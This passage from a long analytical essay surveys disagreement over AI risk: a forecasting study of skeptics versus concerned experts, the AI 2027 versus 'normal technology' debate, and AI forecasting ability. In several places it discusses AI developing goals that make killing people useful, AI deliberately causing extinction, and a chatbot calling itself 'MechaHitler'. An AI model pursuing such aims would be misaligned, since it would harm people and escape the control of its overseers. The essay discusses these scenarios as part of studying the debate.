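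Other questions would widen the gap between the groups. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to give AI safe goals, will say by 2030 that they have halved their estimates of the risk. If they do, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6 percent, while the median skeptic's would not change. But in the median pair for this question, the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33, because both people think the researchers probably won't change their minds, and in that case the concerned one becomes more worried.

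For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 will put the risk of AI extinction at 5 percent or more. So each group's best crux before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably reasoned that people they trust would change their minds only because of good new evidence, rather than planning to follow the crowd. Neither group had much of this trust in the other.

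Several popular topics made no difference to the median person on either side. These included whether the American economy grows by at least 4 percent a year until 2030, whether the American government requires tests before companies deploy AI, and whether AI becomes a partisan issue.

The Riemann proof bears on another of the questions, whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The skeptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did, at 20 percent against 10. But by the participants' own estimates, such a solution should do very little to settle their argument. The median skeptic expected to raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent if it happened, and the median concerned participant put the risk at 20 percent with a solution and about 24 percent without one.

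Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that expectations for 2030 do not explain most of the gap. But they tested only one crux at a time, so they could not say how far several surprises together would move people. There may also be better cruxes that nobody thought of.

### Agreement about a longer future

The third explanation, which had better evidence, was that the two groups expected different things in the long run. Both groups expected powerful AI. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. But when they forecast the year in which AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

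Skeptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and AI might take much longer to master physical work than mental work. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision, compared with the concerned group's 4 percent.

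At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of disasters that AI might cause over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table shows medians, so the columns may not add up to 100.

| At least one of these disasters | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
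| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years the groups are only ten points apart, at 40 and 30 percent, so much of their dispute seems to be about timing. But they also fear different outcomes, which the similar totals partly hide. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's largest worry on the list was that AI would deliberately cause extinction, which they put at 12 percent and the skeptics at 0.02 percent. Nearly all of the skeptics' 7.6 percent total came from outcomes in which humanity survives but suffers, such as a worldwide surveillance state.

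The two groups still disagreed about this century when the question included catastrophes short of extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 32 percent chance that AI will kill more than 60 percent of people within some five-year period before 2100, and the median skeptic gave 1 percent. Behind this was a disagreement about what goals a very advanced AI would develop. Concerned participants thought it would probably develop aims that make killing people useful or acceptable. Skeptics agreed that it might, but saw no reason to think such aims much more likely than harmless ones.

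Cruxes were hard to find even over a longer period. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2 percent. This wide gap made growth a promising candidate for a crux, but participants could not agree on what such growth would mean. Ten said it would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said neither. Some thought an AI able to produce such growth must be fairly easy to control, while others saw it as a warning of how powerful the next one would be.

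The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning about the future usually contain a mistake. The concerned group started from the history of species, where the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out others. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will end humanity or that humanity will survive alongside something smarter than itself.

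This explanation fits the participants' comments, but the institute did not test it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that we can't call trust in theoretical arguments a worldview without checking whether the same people rely on such arguments about other subjects. If they do so only for AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they like. Another reader suggested, more charitably, that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why the future will be different, while someone who expects continuity can point to the past. On that account, the concerned group relied on theory because of the position it was defending. Studying how the same 22 people argue about another topic could help decide between these explanations.

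### How much can 22 people show?

Each group had only 11 people, so chance matters a great deal. Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their data many times to see which cruxes would keep their rank with other, similar participants. A few of the top cruxes did, but the order of most of the skeptics' cruxes was largely due to chance.

The answers also depended on how long people thought. One question was whether AI will cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. After about ten minutes of thought, the median concerned participant said that two such disasters would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37 percent. After about an hour, the median answer was 17 percent, lower than the group's starting forecast. Individual answers after an hour ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

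People may not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants often predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of the response to GPT-4. The 5 percent figure depends on such predictions. The wording of the conditions behind it is also unclear. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong was confused about several of them, and thought one was much harder than the rest and would take a team of human engineers.

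How the institute chose participants is a bigger problem for drawing general lessons about persuasion. All the skeptics had been through the tournament and still put the risk below 1 percent, so their group excluded anyone the tournament's arguments had persuaded. The institute chose the concerned participants because others thought they could defend their view well. The study included few people with views in the middle, who might have been easier to persuade. It therefore shows that committed opponents are hard to persuade, but provides much less evidence about everyone else.

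Open Philanthropy funded the study, and its staff helped choose the concerned group and recommended reading for the skeptics. Its researchers would also judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. If this involvement biased the study toward concern, it should have raised the skeptics' forecasts, but they barely moved. A bigger worry is that other experts, with other arguments for concern, might have persuaded the skeptics more.

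*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, questions the use of single probabilities. Suppose a die has a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that you haven't seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. If most uncertainty about AI is ignorance of this kind, two people with the same evidence could report very different numbers, depending on how they treat what they don't know. That may account for some of the gap, but it can't easily justify the one-in-a-million forecasts that two skeptics gave at the end, because a number that low leaves almost no room for ignorance.

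Opponents in other fields don't often convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with their opponents said that one or both sides had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said neither had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Scholars can at least run a study together and look at the results. The 22 debate participants had only arguments and forecasts to exchange, and no experiment could show them what the world will be like in 2100.

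### Can track records settle it?

If argument doesn't bring superforecasters and experts together, a policymaker can't easily choose between them by their forecasting records so far. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 tournament questions that had answers by then. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change.

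Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, which is some reason to listen to them about how fast it will improve. But four related questions are too few to support a stronger conclusion. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, which made them less accurate there. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. These may not have been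 the same experts, but a habit of expecting rapid change would produce both results.

The most accurate participants also disagreed about the long run. The institute compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Most of the skeptics in the 2023 project were superforecasters, and nobody knows how far their skill extends to events decades away.

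More of the tournament's questions close in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts put the chance at 9 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent. If he does, it would be a clear success for the experts, but it would not show that they are right about extinction. The two sides in 2023 already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, and they disagreed about what it would do.

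## Do the two sides share enough premises to disagree meaningfully?

The skeptics and the concerned group in 2023 could at least see each other's probabilities. For perfectly rational people, that should have been nearly enough to bring agreement. *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), by the mathematician Robert Aumann, proves that two such people must give a claim the same probability if two conditions hold. They must have common priors, meaning that they would give the same probability to everything if neither had any private information. Their current probabilities for the claim must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

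The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Ann and Ben have common priors, Ann gives a claim a probability of 70 percent, Ben gives it 40 percent, and both numbers are common knowledge. Call everything that is common knowledge between them M. Ann may have private information, but her answer is 70 percent in every situation compatible with M, because otherwise Ben couldn't be certain of it. The probability of the claim given M alone is an average over those situations, so it is also 70 percent. The same reasoning about Ben makes it 40 percent. But with common priors there is only one probability given M, so their numbers can't differ. In practice, Ben's number should move Ann because it reflects evidence she hasn't seen.

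Neither condition holds between the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor. The *AI 2027* team publishes dates and probabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that they had not tried to quantify theirs. Scott Alexander of the *AI 2027* team reported in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the team could not get them to commit to a timeline. The priors differ too, since Narayanan and Kapoor start from how electricity and the internet spread, and the *AI 2027* team starts from how fast AI is improving.

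Different priors matter less in the long run than one might expect, provided people agree about evidence. To update, a person multiplies the prior odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Ann gives odds of 1:1 that AI will transform the world by 2035, Ben gives 1:99, and a discovery is ten times more likely if the claim is true. Ann's odds become 10:1, or 91 percent. Ben's become 10:99, or 9 percent. But if Ben thinks the discovery is irrelevant, he stays at 1 percent. The table extends the example to more independent discoveries of the same strength.

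| Discoveries so far | Ann | Ben, if he accepts the evidence | Ben, if he thinks it irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 91% | 1% |

The first discovery drives Ann and Ben further apart, from a gap of 49 points to one of 82, even though they read it in the same way. By the third they nearly agree. In the last column they never will, however much evidence arrives. (Aumann's theorem rules out this case as well, because a prior in his sense includes a view of how likely each piece of evidence would be.)

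### Deep disagreement

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that people can argue productively only if they share many background beliefs and preferences, including beliefs about what counts as a reason. Even a heated argument can meet this condition. Two football fans may shout about Saturday's match and still accept the final score. In a deep disagreement, people dispute the background itself. Fogelin's examples included abortion, where people can agree on the biology and remain opposed because they disagree about what gives a being moral standing. He concluded that such disputes have no rational resolution, even between careful and unbiased people, which leaves only other kinds of persuasion.

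Andrew Lugg replied in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic* (1986) that argument can produce common ground as well as depend on it. People who get stuck can break up the question, set part of it aside, or look for something they both accept. Richard Feldman pointed out in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005) that a disagreement can be resolved without either side winning. If neither side can show that its starting point is better, both can rationally suspend judgment, though this is less helpful to a government that has to make a decision in the meantime. In a third reply, *In Praise of Reason* (2012), Michael Lynch argued that people who can't prove their basic methods to each other may still have practical reasons to prefer public methods that anyone can repeat.

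How far Fogelin's description fits the dispute about AI depends on the details of the two arguments.

### Two accounts of how AI changes the world

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to a changed society into four stages. Researchers invent the method, companies build products with it, people and firms decide to use those products, and finally organizations, laws and habits change in response. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the earlier stages depend on lessons from the later ones, so speeding up invention alone helps less than one would expect.

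Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor compare chess with driving. The program AlphaZero learned to beat every human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where companies could expand their trials only as fast as safety allowed.

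They think most valuable work is more like driving. Much of what a firm knows is not written down, and customers may not let an AI company see the rest. Tests can also mislead. Epic, a hospital software company, had a sepsis prediction tool that did well in validation, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases.

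Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they say their argument would hold even if research on AI methods became arbitrarily fast. They distinguish a system's abilities from its power, and think people can withhold power through ordinary engineering, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically. The strongest version of their argument is that no amount of thinking in a data center can replace a drug trial, a court ruling or a year spent learning how a particular firm works.

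*AI 2027* starts where those limits are weakest, inside AI companies. These companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models, and can put a new one to work on research at once. If that model speeds up the research, the next one comes sooner and does more of the research after that. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as a hospital taking 15 years to buy software, doesn't interrupt this process. Alexander argues that a company with superintelligence can then use it on the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. He expects the change to be continuous, but adds that continuous change can still be dangerously steep.

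Besides AI companies, the adopters that matter most in this account are governments and militaries. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because, they say, it involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. The omission is understandable, but it leaves a central part of the other side's case unanswered.

Alexander also thinks the boldest adopters determine how fast AI is adopted, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most careful ones. His example is the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, which in July 2025 called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, went offline briefly, and was soon answering millions of people's questions again. Because a teenager learns to drive in a few months, Alexander infers that the two decades of road trials for self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently earlier AI learned from data, and he sees no reason why later AI should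 learn as slowly. Those few months may not be all of the teenager's training, however. A reader of the post objected that people seem to already have much of the ability such skills require, since learners on motorcycles steer correctly without anyone explaining the counterintuitive movements involved.

The strongest form of the *AI 2027* argument requires only a few organizations to move fast, while the normal-technology argument is about how long everyone else takes, so each could be right about the organizations it covers.

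### Why each side's questions miss the other

Alexander calls recursive self-improvement the key point of disagreement but finds it "something of a sideshow" in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the bottlenecks they care about lie outside the AI system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They therefore don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, and had seen little reason to discuss it. The *AI 2027* team thinks self-improvement would make all other estimates of what AI can't do out of date.

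The speed of ordinary adoption is central for Narayanan and Kapoor, but Alexander thinks slow adopters matter little if a few powerful users move quickly. The two sides also describe current use differently. Alexander cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. These figures need not conflict, since the surveys covered different doctors and different questions, and a better survey could settle the matter. But Narayanan and Kapoor observe that each side seems to become more certain as more data comes in.

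Some of the disagreement is about method. The *AI 2027* team often asks what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 and considers it a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor offer no scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that writing such scenarios makes sense only within the other worldview, since people's choices could lead to very different futures. Lifland defends the practice in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely to come true in detail. Each side can cite Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) as support. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say that its predictions about society mostly weren't and that Kokotajlo conceded this.

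The two sides also disagree about whether a probability of AI catastrophe means anything. Narayanan and Kapoor say a useful probability needs either similar past events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. Alexander replies that there is little more basis for estimating the probability of nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less and another quarter at 40 percent or more, yet nobody proposes to ignore the risk. He thinks someone who is very unsure whether something is dangerous should not act as if it were safe.

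That is close to what Fogelin described, but the two sides still share more than their exchanges suggest. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They therefore count recursive self-improvement as evidence against their thesis, so they are not in the last column of Ann and Ben's table. The joint essay in Asterisk goes further. In it, both sides agree that if strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, arrives and comes into use within a decade, Narayanan and Kapoor's framework will have failed or stopped being useful. They agree about what that event would mean but disagree about whether it will happen. This makes it an excellent crux, although by the time it resolved the argument, there might be little time left to act on the answer.

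Zvi claims in *The Three AI Pills* that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about future capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with the *AI 2027* team complicates this claim. They would say that they disagree about causes and that they accept indefinitely increasing capabilities, yet they don't expect any laboratory to produce the capability that would change their minds. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, written by an outside observer, reduces their view to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to an AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies, and the choice is that people will keep supervising AI when it becomes tempting not to. Someone could accept the prediction and doubt that people will make that choice, or the reverse.

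Critics in 2026 raised the same points. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions behave and doesn't show what kind of technology they are adopting. This is fair if the question is what AI is, but Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly asking how soon it will change society, which depends heavily on institutions. The essay has a better objection to their claim that AI is not usefully more intelligent than people working with AI. If AI is always compared with a person using AI, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the person. The chess champion Garry Kasparov used to argue that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, but the essay says the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

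Narayanan and Kapoor have found conversation more productive than written rebuttals. By September 2025 they had taken part in eight to ten moderated discussions within a year. Both sides could ask naive questions because someone would edit the recording before publication. This supports Lugg's reply to Fogelin, though the discussions have clarified the dispute more than they have narrowed it.

### Is there anything in between?

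Many people have looked for a position halfway between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the result may be an inconsistent mixture, because each view's claims about causes depend on one another. Suppose Ben takes from *AI 2027* the idea that AI will take over AI research by 2028, and from the other side the idea that law firms will need 20 years to adopt it. He then has to explain why a system that can improve itself so quickly can't deal with whatever slows the law firms down. If he says AI can't overcome those obstacles, he has accepted the normal-technology account, and if he says it will, he must give up the 20-year estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

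Ben can instead give each account a 50 percent chance, which is consistent because it describes his own uncertainty. He can also judge the claims about the economy separately from those about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor say their arguments on the two subjects hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one set without the other.

In May 2026, Thompson sided partly with each camp. He found average economic growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising pay and employment even in jobs that seemed vulnerable, which all fit the normal-technology view of work. But he thought the risks from hacking and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action. In a reply that month, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt a technology before doing harm with it. Their case for calm about misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can stay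 ahead of attackers, and slow diffusion doesn't support it. So someone can coherently take a position between the camps, expecting slow economic change but fast-growing danger.

### The same next few years

In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, and Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to everyone's surprise, found none. Carlini then brought the wider group together to write the joint essay, which came out in November 2025.

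According to that essay, AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automates one part of a job or of AI research, something else will become the bottleneck, so research will accelerate but not dramatically. Systems will mostly be tools that can't work alone for long periods. By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Yet at the end of 2029 it may still fail at a task like booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. In early 2029 the world will probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still employed to do most things and AI unable to discover new science independently. In the long run, AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

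Because the two accounts agree on so much, it is harder to find evidence that favors one over the other. Evidence can do that only if the accounts give it different probabilities. Suppose both give an 80 percent chance that AI will master those benchmarks by 2028. Whether or not it does, someone undecided between the accounts has no reason to move toward either, because both gave that outcome the same probability.

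Even a clear difference may take years to show. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030 when the essay appeared. Suppose strong AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030 under the *AI 2027* account and no chance under the other view, and Ann starts out thinking the two equally likely. If 2031 begins without strong AGI, her odds for the *AI 2027* account become 0.5 to 1. Over those five years, her probability that it is right would have fallen from 50 percent to 33.

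A year later, most of the shared predictions are not yet due. Several are also so cautious that they would be hard to get wrong. The essay calls it only "possible" that AI will master the benchmarks, and says nobody would be very surprised if AI still couldn't book the flight. Judging by the figures Thompson cites, the economy has so far behaved as both sides expected.

Two predictions already look too low. In May 2026, commenting on Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues criticized the company for withholding its code and logs. But they also saw growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. The prediction about science looks further off. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* mentions that OpenAI used a model to disprove a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Common Dreams' *Urgent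 Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. In mathematics, AI was making discoveries more than two years before the date when the essay expected it would still be unable to, though someone could reply that Alpöge and the AI were working together, or that mathematics needs no laboratory.

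Both sides made these mistakes, but they weren't equally committed to the predictions. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would not come before 2029, so surprisingly fast progress fits its view better. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that no new breakthrough should make anyone more skeptical of their thesis, just as the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in 2025 should not have won them converts. This is consistent, because their thesis is about what happens after invention, but it also means that the most visible events in AI can hardly count against it.

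The *AI 2027* team grades its scenario against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead revise their forecasts and put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. They also acknowledge misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI had not moved, which they call their biggest error.

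They had moved their dates later by the time of the joint essay. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his median date for the "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

A simple version of the team's newer method shows how much such a date depends on disputed facts about the present. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. He also estimates that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, so it would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If programmers are now only 1.04 times as fast, which is the low end of a METR study and roughly the lowest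 figure he considers plausible, the gain has to grow from 0.04 to 19. That takes 8.9 doublings, or 44 months.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views less, and Narayanan still speaks of decades. The titles in *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, include one from June 2026 on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't", and one from August on early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The two sides are not far apart on the present state of AI. Anthropic, whose staff expect far more from self-improvement, also wrote in 2026 that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

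The joint essay ended by saying that its writers were working together on metrics that would show early which of the two futures is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor's list, which runs to August 2026, contains no such joint set of indicators. It does include CRUX, a project with many contributors that tests AI on long, messy tasks. The AI Futures Project worked with Epoch AI and the AI Digest on a forecasting survey that, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, helps to track something like the *AI 2027* worldview. Both projects are useful, but neither provides a set of measurements whose meaning the two camps have agreed on beforehand.

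### Can AI out-forecast people?

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. This prediction can be tested without waiting for strong AGI. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. Machines far surpass people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, but chance makes much of the error in forecasting elections unavoidable, and they think good human forecasters are already close to the limit.

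Alexander accepted that forecasting accuracy has a limit but saw no reason to put it at the human level. He argued that a writer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, while one in 2010 would have chosen individual superforecasters and one in 2020 teams of them. He added that evolution on the African savanna had not selected people for accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor were baffled by this, because they had argued at length that human ability is not a matter of biology. By "human performance" they mean what people can do with their training, data and tools, and they expect it to improve. Alexander cited such improvement to refute their thesis, but they considered it the central part of that thesis.

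By mid-2026 there were AI forecasting results to argue about. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes systems that guide a general model through lengthy research before it gives a probability. One founder said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. In the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about 50 questions, people took the first two places and an AI came third. Alexander concludes that the best people and the best AIs are too close to separate, though AI may be slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

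Other comparisons favored people more clearly. On Metaculus's scale, professional forecasters scored 36. Alexander estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31, by extending a trend and adding an allowance for the research process, and expected them to catch up in about six months. Metaculus had also run four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025 that matched a team of professionals against a team of the best AI systems, and the professionals scored higher in all four. Those contests are old by AI standards, but they are the closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about teams. A profit on Kalshi is weaker evidence, because a machine can search hundreds of markets for mistaken prices without judging any one question better than a good human would.

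ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI with a group of superforecasters from 2024, has its own problems. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects that many of the questions are about weather, sports and financial data, where access to data helps more than judgment. One superforecaster noted that with so many AI systems taking part, one will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by luck. Early in 2026, superforecasters were still almost 50 percent more accurate than the nearest AI on questions from prediction markets. Even so, the median superforecaster in the LEAP survey expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, sooner than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033).

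*AI Is Not Normal Technology* says that events are already falsifying both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions. On forecasting, it cites a projection that AI will close the remaining gap of about 20 percent with superforecasters by mid-2027. The projection may prove wrong, and a tie would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since they predicted only that AI would not pull well ahead. On persuasion, the essay cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, usually out-argued people in one-on-one debates. But the prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and a listener gives up nothing by changing an opinion in a debate.

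A fair test would require the two sides to agree on what "meaningfully" means and which tools the human team may use. If the team may consult the best AI forecaster, AI can win only when people make its forecasts worse, as eventually happened in chess. If the team may use only simple tools, AI has a real chance of winning, and the result would also matter for controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is much easier to control if it is not meaningfully more capable than people working with it. An AI that far outperformed the best human teams would weaken that argument, though it would be little evidence of how quickly law firms change.

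Alexander usually disagrees with them, but he says he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. If AI forecasting levels off near the best humans, he writes, their predictions about persuasion and research may also be right, at least for now. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

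He also asked two of the new systems whether the United States and China will sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centers are doing. Their forecasts were 1 percent and 2.2 percent. The question matters to him, and his movement has put much of its money and effort into trying to bring about such a treaty. He decided that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question, and admitted that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.

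## How do unfinished systems invite hopes and fears?

Scott Alexander could dismiss the AI forecasts of a treaty without contradicting any known fact, because nobody yet knows how well such systems predict diplomacy. Much of the argument about AI concerns questions like this, which the evidence doesn't yet settle. Suppose an AI agent completes half of the day-long programming tasks a company gives it. That record fits two comparisons. Ann compares the agent to a trainee who will be running the department in three years. Ben compares it to a pocket calculator, which got cheaper and faster for decades but never took charge of anything.

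People use analogies to predict what an unfinished technology will become. They don't need one for a finished product like a refrigerator, because they already know what it does. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, LeCun compares it to the turbojet, and people who fear extinction compare it to the arrival of a more intelligent species. The choice of analogy can depend on a person's temperament or financial interests as well as on the evidence. Long before ChatGPT, scholars of science and technology described several ways this happens.

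### Promises that attract money

The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente argued in the 1990s that promises about a technology affect its development. In his words, they can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions" (quoted in Brown and Michael, *A Sociology of Expectations*, 2003). *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes the process as a cycle. Researchers start with a vague idea of what a technology could do. Sponsors who like the idea fund it but want something more specific in return. The results support a more detailed promise, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the technology may fulfil the promise, but it doesn't always. Borup, van Lente and two colleagues reviewed this research in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006).

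An AI company that expects to build AGI can persuade investors to pay for computing power. The computing power helps it build better models, which make its next request more persuasive. Rivals who share the expectation have a reason to hurry. Fisher and Severini find this idea in a 1993 paper that Vinge wrote for NASA. Vinge gave competition as another reason to expect superintelligence, because he thought people would stop at nothing to build it first.

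In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays by company leaders, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published within weeks of each other in 2024. Altman's is about a thousand words and Amodei's about ten thousand, but Barkett finds the same rhetorical moves in both. Each writer declines the role of prophet but goes on to predict the future. Each presents AGI as the next step in human history, admits to risks within a hopeful story, and implies that companies like his own are needed to make it turn out well. Barkett reasons that competitors have an incentive to sound different, so the similarity probably comes from the position their companies share. That is plausible, but as Barkett concedes, two essays can't rule out imitation. The comparison also can't show whether anyone believed the essays or whether their forecasts are right.

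Vague promises can last longer than precise ones. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) coins "deep hype" for promises so grand and distant that nobody can check them yet, which keeps investment flowing for longer than ordinary hype does. A company that promises a better insulin has failed if the insulin doesn't work, whereas one that promises AGI can change the product, the date or the definition. The concept explains well how a promise survives disappointment, but it explains AI in general less well, because some of the industry's promises do have dates and tests, and AI has met several of them early.

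Money also can't guarantee the result. Brown and Michael interviewed people who had worked on transplanting animal organs into humans. In the early 1990s, new ways of altering pigs' genes had persuaded many of them that the immune system would soon stop rejecting pig organs. One British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996, and a researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if everyone would get a pig's heart at fifty. Researchers overcame the first kind of rejection but then discovered other kinds.

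Some of the people Brown and Michael interviewed had concluded that new fields always promise too much, and they expected stem cells to disappoint too. Brown and Michael point out that this reasoning can become circular. If people treat high hopes as proof that a technology is immature, and its immaturity as proof that the hopes are too high, they never have to examine the technology. The pig organs illustrate the danger. In January 2022, about a quarter of a century after the company's target date, surgeons in Maryland put a genetically modified pig's heart into a living patient, who survived for two months.

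Expectations can also prevent what they predict. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, starts with bank runs, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. But if enough people expect AI to take away their jobs or influence, they may organize to stop it. Jedlička criticizes recent scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI for leaving out meaningful opposition. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before such AI exists.

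### The first promises of AI

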